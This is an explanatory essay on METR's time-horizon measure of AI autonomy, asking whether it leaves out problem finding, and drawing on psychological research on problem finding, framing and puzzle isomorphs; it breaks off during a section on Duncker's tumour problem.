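# Problem finding and problem solving in measurements of how long AI can work on its own

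## What does a time horizon measure, and what is problem finding?

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, counted in the time they take a person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and maintains a public chart that plots each model's horizon against its release date. The trend rises steeply, and forecasters extend it to estimate when AI systems will manage projects that now take a person a month or longer.

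Researchers introduced the time horizon because scores on different ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, are hard to compare. When models reach the top of one benchmark, researchers move on to a harder one whose scale isn't connected to the first. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans can place a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2026 on the same scale.

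However, someone has already chosen each task, described it and attached a test of success before the AI system receives it. Outside a benchmark, a good deal of the work is noticing that something needs doing, deciding that it matters more than the other things on the list, and defining it clearly enough that someone can start. This is *problem finding*. *Problem solving* is reaching the goal once somebody has framed the problem. How well a measure of problem solving can serve as a measure of autonomy depends on how much problem finding real work involves and how hard that finding is.

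### From a set of tasks to a number

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first assembled 170 automatically scored tasks. Most came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering, and 66 were steps of 30 seconds or less, which the researchers wrote so that the suite could measure early models too. In a three-second task, the agent picks out the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a task of just under an hour, it writes a script that converts data from one format to another, and has to infer the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it speeds up a program for testing trading strategies, with a 30-fold improvement as the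 target.

METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and recorded more than 800 timed attempts, totaling about 2,500 hours. These times are called *human baselines*. The people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow worker distorts less than an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times for them.

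Next, AI agents try the same tasks. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results to it. In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the researchers set the threshold for success at human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and they fall by roughly similar amounts each time the length doubles, so METR works with the logarithm of human time. Written with logarithms to base 2, the curve is

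P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h/t)))

where t is the human time for the task, and h and b are the two numbers that the fit produces for each agent. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b sets how quickly success drops away on either side.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which lets us estimate the slope b. If the factor is five, P is 0.8 at t = h/5, where log2(h/t) is log2(5), or 2.32. The formula gives 0.8 when the exponential equals one quarter, so 2.32·b must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39, and b is about 0.6. For a task twice as long as the agent's 50% horizon, the logarithm is −1 and P = 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. On a task ten times as long as that horizon, the agent would still succeed about one time in eight.

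The curve is shallow, so an agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and the agent is dependable only on very small tasks. With b at 0.6, the task length for 99% success would be about one two-hundredth of h, though nobody has measured it. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the paper, explained in a later note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. He also warned against reading the 80% horizon as a separate measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon.

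A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still solve some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running list of results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and another third on none. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third. For most of these tasks, something other than length determined the outcome, and the curve averages over it.

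Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The relationship is close to linear except between about two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for the AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

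### Where the figures stand

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The *doubling time*, the time it takes the best models' horizon to double, was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. For 80% horizons, it was 204 days.

Growth has since sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling time of four months on the chart before METR's latest update. At that rate horizons grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old rate. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that it adds longer tasks and some that require judgement, and that some capabilities are still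 improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

Time horizon estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated four hours and 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which succeeded Opus 4.5 in early 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the task suite had few very long tasks, the human times for many of those were guesses, and the best models were already solving nearly everything in the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

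Stronger models have come out since. Extrapolating from twelve hours in February, with a doubling every four months, would give roughly 70 hours by December 2026, or a little under two working weeks, but this is no substitute for a measurement.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain, which METR's method does not do. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much more sensitive. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This fits what Kwa and colleagues expected, since a set of tasks that happens to be too easy or too hard shifts every model's horizon in the same direction without changing the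 slope of the trend.

ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test whether METR's stronger recruits took on the harder tasks. If so, the harder the task, the more its recorded time would be too short, and the doubling time would be wrong as well. Kwa's note for METR points out that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a consistent error in the estimates of how long those tasks take people could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Both problems concern the long tasks, which are the ones that distinguish today's models from each other.

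### What the number does not mean

A time horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% chance of success. The most common misreading, which Kwa lists first among misinterpretations in his note for METR, is that a system with a two-hour horizon can work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent half an hour. An agent can also run for a day and achieve nothing. The labour must be serial, so METR does not regard a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour.

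With the slope worked out above, an agent with a five-hour horizon would fail one in five one-hour jobs, so an employer can't simply hand over everything shorter than five hours. Kwa argues that some work, where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, isn't worth automating below a success rate of about 98%. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures are probably more complicated and each takes longer to sort out.

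Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. Even within software, a task's length does not always predict its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI built from paid freelance jobs, the price of a job had no correlation with the models' success at it. Price should be a decent proxy for hours of work, and Kwa wrote that he still did not know why there was no correlation.

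The choice of tasks may also bias the result. METR's designers mostly build tasks that current models fail but that models might manage in a year or two. They also need *verifiable tasks*, whose results a program can check quickly and objectively. AI companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding the attempts that pass. Kwa thinks it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at least somewhat, because a benchmark maker would have to build more realistic training environments than the companies do. The human in the comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows it well.

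Kwa's last caution is about very long horizons. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can take a person's place on a three-year project while a manager gives the usual feedback, or that it can do the person's whole job with no guidance. Kwa says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involves going back and forth with a human. Much of what a manager provides over three years is direction about what to look at next, what to drop, and what would count as finished. The method can't measure whether an AI system can do without that direction.

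### Five stages of a piece of work

We can divide a piece of work into noticing, choosing, framing, solving and checking. Suppose an online shop for garden tools is losing customers and nobody knows why.

Orders have fallen from 500 a week to 430. No alarm goes off, because the site is running and autumn is always slow. One employee compares the figures with last autumn's and notices that as many people visit the site as before, but fewer of them buy.

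*Choosing.* That same week a supplier is late, the accounting software needs replacing, and the shop has only one programmer. Somebody has to decide that the missing orders come first, with little more than a guess about how much they are costing the shop and whether anyone can find the cause.

A *framing* here means a statement of a problem that gives its goal, its boundaries, the relevant information and the test of success. "We are losing customers" is too vague for a programmer to work on. A competitor may have cut its prices, a new advertisement may be bringing in people who only want to look around, or the site may be putting buyers off. Each of these would require different work, probably by a different person. The employee checks where visitors leave and finds that most of the lost ones are on phones and give up at the address form. She tries the form on her own phone, and it rejects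 a valid postcode. Now she can write the problem down: the form must accept every valid postcode on a phone, nothing else on the site may break, and a list of 200 real addresses will be the test.

*Solving.* The programmer finds the faulty rule and rewrites it, which takes an hour.

*Checking.* All 200 addresses go through, so the repair does what the framing required. The shop will know whether the framing was right only in a few weeks, when it can see whether orders have recovered. If they haven't, somebody has to frame the problem again.

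A benchmark task normally begins after the problem has been framed, when only the solving is left. METR designs its tasks to be "self-contained and well-specified", with success criteria that a program can evaluate. A benchmark version of the shop's problem would supply the site's code, the employee's written statement and the 200 addresses, and a program would run the test at the end. Timing would start at that point for both the AI agent and the human baseline. If the employee had needed three days to get from the sales figures to the postcode form, those days would not be counted, and the repair would be recorded as a one-hour task.

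The same is true of METR's eight-hour example. At a real firm, someone would first have had to notice that slow testing was holding the traders back, decide that fixing it was worth a day of an engineer's time, and choose to make the program faster rather than, say, run fewer tests.

But solving these tasks still involves some problem finding. In the nine-minute simulation task, the agent knows from the start that the input files contain a bug, but it has to find the bug itself. METR describes its typical multi-hour task as something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Long tasks contain small problems that the instructions don't mention, and an agent that can't find them will fail. The suite doesn't require the agent to decide that the system needs debugging or to set the test for when the work is done.

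Psychologists who study creativity distinguish between *presented problems*, which somebody else gives to the solver, and *discovered problems*, which the solver has to identify and formulate. The label depends partly on who has the problem. The postcode form was a discovered problem for the employee and, an hour later, a presented one for the programmer. A METR task gives an agent a presented problem, which sometimes contains a few smaller discovered ones.

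### Two claims in one question

Do time horizons miss the harder part of the work? Someone who answers yes is making two claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that time horizons omit problem finding. This claim is about the measure, so we can test it by checking how much of the problem finding in each task someone did before the agent began. The debugging example suggests that "omit" is a little too strong.

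The other claim, which is about people and AI systems, is that problem finding is harder than problem solving. This is ambiguous because "harder" can mean several things. On METR's scale, a harder task is one that takes a skilled person longer, so the employee's three-day task is harder than the programmer's one-hour task. But the employee may have spent most of those days waiting for sales figures. Deciding to put the missing orders ahead of the accounting software might have taken her ten minutes, and many people would have decided wrongly. "Harder" could also mean that fewer people can do the task, that AI systems fail at it more often, or that they improve at it more slowly. A task can be harder in one of these senses but not in the others.

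Either claim could be true without the other. Horizons may leave out problem finding, but this matters little if an agent able to repair the form could have found the fault just as easily. Or finding may be the harder part, but long tasks may already include so much of it that the horizon reflects the difficulty. If both claims are true, an AI system could reach a horizon of a month and still depend on a person to decide what it should work on.

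## Is problem finding a separate skill in people, and is it the harder one?

Scientists praised problem finding long before anyone tried to measure it. Einstein and Infeld wrote in 1938 that formulating a problem is "often more essential than its solution", because the solution may take only mathematical or experimental skill. That is an opinion about what matters in physics, and it doesn't show whether people in general find posing a problem harder than solving one. In the 1960s, two psychologists at the University of Chicago set out to observe people posing problems and score how they did it.

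### Art students and a table of objects

Jacob Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi studied artists because a painter usually has to decide what the problem is before working on it. They described the experiment in a 1971 paper, reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014), and in a 1976 book, *The Creative Vision*.

Thirty-one men in their third or fourth year at a leading American art school came into a studio one at a time. One table held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a polished gear shift and a floppy velvet hat. Each student arranged whichever objects he liked on a second table and then drew them, with no time limit, while an observer took notes and photographs. Most of the students said afterwards that this was very close to how they normally worked.

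Before a student started drawing, the observer counted how many objects he touched and noted which ones he chose. Students scored higher for choosing objects that few others picked and for exploring the objects. A student who only carried the objects across scored 1, one who held them up or felt their weight scored 2, and one who experimented with them, by looking through the lens or folding the hat into new shapes, scored 3. A student who both handled the objects in this way and experimented with them scored 5. The researchers combined these measures into a total for problem formulation, and scored three other kinds of behaviour while the student drew. Five well-known artists and critics, who didn't know whose work they were looking at, then rated each drawing for originality, craftsmanship and overall value.

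In the correlations below, 1 would mean that the score and the rating rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

| Behaviour | Originality | Craftsmanship | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects touched | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Rarity of the chosen objects | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Exploration of the objects | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
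| **Total before drawing** | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Share of the time that passed before the final structure appeared | 0.08 | −0.18 | 0.09 |
| Switching paper or medium, or rearranging the objects | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Departing from the arrangement in the drawing | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| **Total while drawing** | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Students who explored more before drawing made more original drawings (a correlation of 0.54), and the link with craftsmanship was much weaker. The three ratings overlapped heavily, so the researchers also calculated the correlation with originality while holding the other two ratings constant, and it rose to 0.67. This is the study's best evidence that finding a problem and executing a solution are different skills. But the study had only 31 students, so the true value behind the 0.54 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75.

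Popular accounts emphasize how long the artists took. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes one group who treated the drawing as a problem to solve and another who spent much of their time finding and formulating a visual problem. Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting* adds that critics found the slow group's drawings more original. But the 1971 paper measured how late in the session a drawing's final structure emerged, and that was the one behaviour with practically no relation to originality. What the students did with the objects was related to originality.

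The highest correlation listed, 0.61, is for changes students made after they had started drawing: moving things around on the paper, changing their relative sizes or adding things that weren't on the table. Much of the problem finding therefore took place during the solving. A student's total before drawing was also a rather weak predictor of their total while drawing, with a correlation of only 0.34. If problem finding is a skill, someone can apparently show it at one stage of the work and not at another.

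Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The judges saw all 31 drawings, so a student who picked the lens, which hardly anyone else drew, would have produced a picture unlike the others whatever he had thought about beforehand. This objection applies less to exploration, which had the stronger correlation. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality, and they doubted that the link would hold in a culture that did not prize originality. Their students also knew from the start that they were to make a still life and which objects they could use, so in the terms used for the garden-tool shop, the experiment covers framing but hardly any noticing or choosing.

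Moore repeated the design in 1985 with middle-school pupils who wrote instead of drawing, and got a similar result. *Problem finding in art*, a page from HKU, an arts university in Utrecht, describes both studies.

### What became of the artists

The researchers traced 27 of the 31 students five years after they graduated. According to Boing Boing, eight of the 11 students ranked lowest for problem finding had given up art entirely, while the top-ranked students were still painting. The education site edCircuit dates this follow-up to seven years after the experiment, which is consistent with Boing Boing's account because some of the students had two years of school left. It also says the researchers checked again eleven years later and found that the problem finders had been the more successful artists.

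This result is striking for a score based on one drawing session, but the group was very small, and one trait could explain both findings. For example, a student who badly wanted to be an artist might have handled every object on the table and also put up with five years of poverty.

Later success seems to have depended on other things. About twenty years after the larger project began, Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues contacted 64 of its 281 students. Only a handful had become well known in art. They were more sociable, practical and career-minded than the rest, and more willing to give up personal expression for recognition. The most successful of them tailored his work to suit the business side of the art world. Many students whom their teachers had thought highly original were not good at promoting themselves and disappeared from the art scene. Career success is therefore a poor test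 of whether someone finds good problems, because other people decide which work gets attention.

### The later numbers

*Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) pooled 40 studies from 1960 to 2015, with 6,649 participants ranging from children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was about 0.22. Squared, that means about 5% of the variation in creativity is associated with variation in problem finding. The art students' correlation of 0.54 would give 29%. Early studies with few participants often produce larger effects than later ones, so the lower figure is the safer guide.

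Even that figure is hard to interpret. Many tests of problem finding ask people to list as many problems as they can, and many tests of creativity ask for as many ideas as possible, so a fluent talker will do well on both. More importantly, the pooled correlation is between problem finding and creativity, not problem solving, so it doesn't show whether good solvers are also good finders, or whether people are worse at finding problems or at solving them.

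Psychologists study a skill close to framing, which they call problem construction. In *Process-Based Measures of Creative Problem-Solving Skills*, Mumford, Baughman and colleagues (1996) gave undergraduates ill-defined problems and asked them to pick the most useful restatements from a list. Students who picked better restatements later produced better and more original solutions to separate tasks in management and advertising. This suggests that framing contributes to solving, but it also means that the two skills tend to occur in the same people.

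### What experts do before they start solving

Research on expertise suggests that people who frame problems well in one subject don't necessarily do so in others, which is evidence against framing being a general talent.

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as two involving a block on a slope. The doctoral students grouped problems by the physical principle needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy. They might put a block on a slope together with a weight on a spring, and separate two slope problems that called for different laws. The two groups therefore interpreted the same problems differently before they began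 solving them.

In *Problem-Solving Skill in the Social Sciences*, Voss, Greene and colleagues (1983) gave people a problem that, unlike textbook problems, has no right answer. Participants imagined running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests and said aloud how they would raise production. Specialists on the Soviet Union devoted about 24% of what they said to describing the problem, including its causes, what earlier governments had tried, and limits such as the amount of farmable land and the official ideology. Students devoted about 1% to this and went straight to proposing remedies. Chemistry professors answered much as the students did, even though they frame problems in their own work.

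The chemists are the most informative group because they had strong general research habits, yet these did not help them frame a problem about Soviet farms. In these studies, good framing depended mostly on knowing the subject, as good solving does. That counts against a separate skill of problem finding that carries over from one subject to another, but framing could still be a separate *activity* that novices skip.

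In both studies the experimenter chose the problem. The physicists did not have to notice anything odd about a block on a slope, and the specialists were not asked whether harvests were the Soviet Union's most pressing problem.

### Simon's case that finding is a form of solving

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, argued that there is no sharp line between well-structured and ill-structured problems. An *ill-structured problem* is one whose goal, permitted steps or test of success is left open at the start. Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to know whether programs that solved puzzles could also handle such problems. He counted a problem as well structured only if it had a definite test for any proposed solution, a full description of the situations and moves a solver might consider, and an accurate account of how the outside world would respond.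 A solver also had to be able to use all of this with a practical amount of computation.

Hardly any problem passes Simon's test for being well structured. Even chess fails, because no real player can calculate the best move that in principle exists in every position. Players rely on rough estimates of which positions are good, and each reply from the opponent changes what they have to work out next. Proving theorems can also fail the test, because a mathematician who gets stuck may bring in an idea from outside the system. Simon concluded that most problems in the world are ill structured, and that they become well structured while somebody prepares them for a solver. METR's task designers do this kind of preparation.

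In his account, people manage by alternating between recalling requirements and solving the small problem those requirements define. An architect starts with little more than "design a house". That brings to mind what any house needs, such as a floor plan, a structure and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind plumbing, heating and electricity. When the architect reaches the heating, the requirements come from memory or a reference book, such as 70 degrees indoors, a certain minimum temperature outside and a certain loss of heat through the walls. The architect now has a small, well-structured problem and can solve it by ordinary search, which means trying possible steps and using rules of thumb to decide which ones look promising. The half-finished plan then reminds the architect of the next set of requirements. The architect is therefore working on a well-structured problem over any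 short stretch, even though the project as a whole is never well structured.

Simon acknowledged that the weak point is coordination. An architect who is busy with the heating can forget why the windows were small. Large organisations deal with this by holding meetings. Simon quoted a description of how the British navy designed a battleship in the 1920s, with some fourteen departments each adding requirements and round-table conferences to settle the conflicts.

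Some critics of early AI argued that structuring a problem was the real work, and that programs only did what was left over. Simon replied, as he and his colleague Allen Newell had before, that if structuring were the whole difficulty, a person who worked through several puzzles of the same type would find only the first one hard. This refutes the claim that *all* of the difficulty lies in structuring, but it is a much weaker argument against the claim that most of it does in work where each problem is new. The employee at the garden-tool shop can't reuse the framing of the postcode fault when a supplier starts sending the wrong rakes. Simon also granted that people put much of their effort into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. A problem's wording can also change how hard people find it, even when its underlying structure stays the same.

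*The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) re-examined Simon's claim after four decades of further research, comparing puzzles, classroom exercises and design problems. Reed agreed with Simon that the same principles cover all three, but added that the principles apply differently as problems become less structured.

But both of Simon's main examples begin with an assignment. A client has already decided to build a house, and the First Sea Lord has asked for a battleship with a certain speed and armour. The loop explains how a vague assignment turns into definite ones, but not where the vague assignment came from.

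### Surprise, and who goes looking

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) used his own career as evidence of how people find problems. He argued that they find new problems while working on old ones, when they notice something they didn't expect. He compared this to coming across gold while picking wildflowers.

As a student in 1935, Herbert Simon studied public recreation in Milwaukee for one of his professors. One city unit maintained the playgrounds and another supplied the staff who led activities, and the two disputed how to divide the money. According to economic theory, a rational city would divide the budget so that the last dollar spent on maintenance did as much good as the last dollar spent on activity leaders. Nobody was thinking in those terms, and Simon couldn't see how they could, since nobody knew how to compare a tidier playground with a better activity leader.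 He had found a new problem, which was how people decide when they can't do what the theory requires. He worked on it for 52 years and wrote that he had never had to find another.

Simon concluded that surprise requires preparation. If he hadn't known economics, the budget dispute would have looked perfectly natural to him. This fits the evidence on expertise, since people need to know a subject well to have expectations that can turn out to be wrong. He also pointed to KEKADA, a program he had written with Deepak Kulkarni to imitate the research strategy of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who worked out how the body makes urea. KEKADA searches for an explanation when a result contradicts its prediction. Simon admitted that he had not worked out what rules it would have needed to make his Milwaukee discovery.

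The two men argued about this in *New Ideas in Psychology* in 1988. In his reply, "Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One", Csikszentmihalyi objected that programs of this kind had no curiosity or motives. A person has to pick one concern out of many vague ones, decide that it deserves years of attention, and sometimes refuse problems that others hand them. Thousands of investigators as well trained as Alexander Fleming had old culture dishes lying around, but Fleming was the one who took the trouble to look at his. Describing how he reasoned after he saw the mould doesn't explain why he looked.

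He made a sharper objection to BACON, another of Simon's programs, which rediscovers scientific laws from tables of measurements. He argued that BACON succeeds because its programmers give it data they already know contain a law, along with the means to describe one. A bright high-school student could repeat the great discoveries with the same help, and nobody would call the student creative.

Csikszentmihalyi was right about BACON, and Simon's own essay supports him. The program was given the right table of data, so it did not have to search for one. Simon compared finding laws in data to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins by telling the cook to catch a rabbit. He recalled coming across such clean social data only once in his life. Those data showed that the second most common word in a book appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on.

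The argument about motives is less conclusive. A full explanation of Fleming's discovery must include his reason for looking, but it doesn't follow that looking takes a different kind of thinking or is harder. A person who knew no economics, however curious, would have noticed nothing odd at the Milwaukee budget meetings. Csikszentmihalyi also suggested that finding and solving problems might call for opposite or unrelated mental strategies, though he acknowledged that there was little hard evidence for this. His main support was that brilliant students arrive at graduate school with 17 years of practice at solving problems, yet few can identify an important new one for a thesis. But those students have had hardly any practice at finding problems, so their difficulty may be due more to their schooling than to the nature of the skill.

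The disagreement is partly about definitions. If "search" includes searching for something to work on, then finding a problem is by definition a form of solving one, and no experiment could show otherwise. An experiment could test whether people who are good at one are also good at the other, by scoring the same people separately on each in the same subject. The art study comes closest to this, with originality and craftsmanship as rough stand-ins for finding and solving, and its results indicate that the two abilities are partly separate.

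### Harder in which sense?

On METR's scale, a harder task is one that takes people longer, and there is little evidence that finding problems takes longer than solving them. Even the specialists on Soviet farming, who dwelt on representing the problem more than the other participants did, spent only a quarter of their talk on it. Simon noticed his own problems within moments but took decades to work through them. He first saw the figures on word frequency in about 1936 and found an explanation for them in 1954. He also remarked that structuring takes up much of the effort in problem solving, which suggests the opposite, but he gave no measurements. None of these studies timed how long people took to notice a problem, and it would be difficult to decide when to start timing.

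It is hard to judge how rare problem finding is. Csikszentmihalyi's graduate students and Fleming's inattentive rivals suggest that few people find important problems, but neither example includes a count. The art experiment doesn't provide one either, because it gave students points for scoring above the group's median, which about half of any group will do. By contrast, when Simon searched the literature before publishing on his word-frequency problem, he learned that three others had reached much the same explanation for patterns of this kind: Yule in 1924 for the number of species in a genus, and Champernowne and Mandelbrot in 1953 for incomes and for language. Once the right data are available, several well-prepared people may see the same problem. Good problems are probably rare, but this could be because few people are in a position to see them, not because few have the talent.

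People can learn to frame problems within a subject if they spend years studying it, as the physics students show, but the claim that problem finding is harder to teach than problem solving remains unproven. In *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024) reviewed five decades of studies and found that training raised creativity scores by a respectable 0.53 standard deviations on average. They also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the effect to around 0.3. Fewer than one study in ten had enough participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. These results are only indirect evidence about problem finding because they concern creativity in general, and they come without a matching figure for training in problem solving.

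The case that problem finding is harder is strongest if "harder" means more difficult to check. Simon's first requirement for a well-structured problem was a definite test of the solution. Framing a problem includes producing that test, so there can't be a ready-made one for the framing itself. Rittel and Webber (1973) took this furthest in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" ones that science handles, and argued that nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively or show that a policy is simply correct or false. If one official blames street crime on a shortage of police and another blames it on a shortage of jobs, each can meet a target that the other considers irrelevant.

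The art judges' ratings qualify this slightly. Agreement between individual judges was low for originality (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement) and even lower for craftsmanship (0.22), so in drawing, the execution is no easier to check than the idea. Execution is easier to check in fields like programming, where a quick test can confirm that a repair works but, as with the shop's postcode form, can't confirm that the problem was framed correctly.

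## How much does the way a problem is put change its difficulty for people?

Researchers can measure how much wording affects a problem's difficulty by giving two groups of people the same problem in different words and comparing how long each group takes. Psychologists have done this since the 1970s, mostly with puzzles, because they can prove that two versions of a puzzle are the same problem.

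### The Tower of Hanoi, with monsters

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes. The solver moves the top disk from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, until the disks reach a target arrangement. With three disks there are only 27 arrangements, because each disk can be on any of the three pegs and the disks on a peg are always stacked in order of size.

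John Hayes and Herbert Simon disguised this puzzle as two stories about monsters. In one, a small, a medium and a large monster each hold a globe of the wrong size, and they pass the globes around until each monster has the one that matches his size. They may pass only one globe at a time, a monster with two globes may give away only the larger, and nobody may pass a globe to a monster who holds a larger one. The globes are the disks and the monsters are the pegs, with the order of sizes reversed. In the other story, the monsters keep their globes and make them shrink or grow. If two monsters hold globes of the same size, only the larger monster may change his, and no monster may change his globe to the size of one that a larger monster holds. The monsters are the disks, and the three possible globe sizes are the pegs.

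Psychologists call such puzzles *isomorphs*. We can pair each arrangement in one puzzle with an arrangement in the other so that every legal move in one matches a legal move in the other. In both monster stories, the small monster starts with the large globe, the medium monster with the small one and the large monster with the medium one. The shortest solution to either takes five moves.

A computer program searching through the 27 arrangements would need the same amount of work for both stories, but people took about twice as long to solve the one with shrinking and growing globes. *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, 1985) then compared a wider range of isomorphs. People took 16 times as long to solve the hardest as they did the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

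They attributed much of the difference to memory load. With real pegs, a solver can see from the top disks whether a move is legal, and doesn't have to remember the rule against moving a buried disk because the disks above it are in the way. The shrinking and growing globes demand much more memory. Suppose the medium monster has a small globe and needs to enlarge it to medium. The solver has to imagine the globe at its new size, look for another globe of that size, see that the large monster is holding one, and then compare the two monsters instead of the two globes. The move turns out to be illegal, so the solver has to try another, with little memory left for planning.

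People spent most of their time on moves that barely brought them closer to the goal. Once they had used the rules enough to plan two moves ahead, they finished quickly. Familiarity also mattered. In a version about acrobats standing on each other's shoulders, people were slower when the rules put the large acrobats on top of the small ones.

The ratio of sixteen compares the two extremes, and the ratio of two for the monster stories may be more typical of the effect of rewording. Every version also had a clear goal, a full set of rules and an obvious test of success. The experiments therefore show how much a clumsy framing adds to a problem's difficulty, and the lack of any framing could add more.

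### A board with two corners missing

In another puzzle, the statement is short and clear but gives no clue to the idea that solves it. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes will cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. If two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62?

Most people start by placing dominoes, which doesn't solve the problem. Even the intact board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways, so nobody will try every arrangement on the damaged one by hand. Thinking about colour solves it. A domino always covers one black square and one white one. The two missing corners are opposite, so they have the same colour, and the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Thirty-one dominoes would need 31 of each, so the task is impossible.

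Kaplan and Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990) tested people on this puzzle, known as the mutilated checkerboard, using four kinds of board. The squares were blank, coloured, labelled "black" and "pink", or labelled "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board generally found the proof sooner than people with the blank one, perhaps because bread and butter go together and so made them think about pairs. Solvers could have supplied the information in the labels themselves, since anyone can colour in a blank grid.

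Kaplan and Simon described the solver's work as a search for a better representation of the problem, which is close to Simon's argument that structuring a problem is itself a kind of search. It helped solvers to notice what stayed the same across failed attempts, for example that the two squares left uncovered were always the same colour.

A presented problem can still leave some of the framing to the solver. The checkerboard puzzle is as well specified as any METR task, with a yes-or-no answer and a proof that takes a minute to check, yet people spend nearly all their time finding a way to look at it. If the instructions added "count the squares of each colour", it would probably take a few minutes. The human baseline for such a task therefore depends on how much the instructions hint at the solution.

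### The general and the tumour

A problem's framing also includes the relevant information, and picking that out can be most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Karl Duncker's problem about a patient with a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy only the tumour? One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour.

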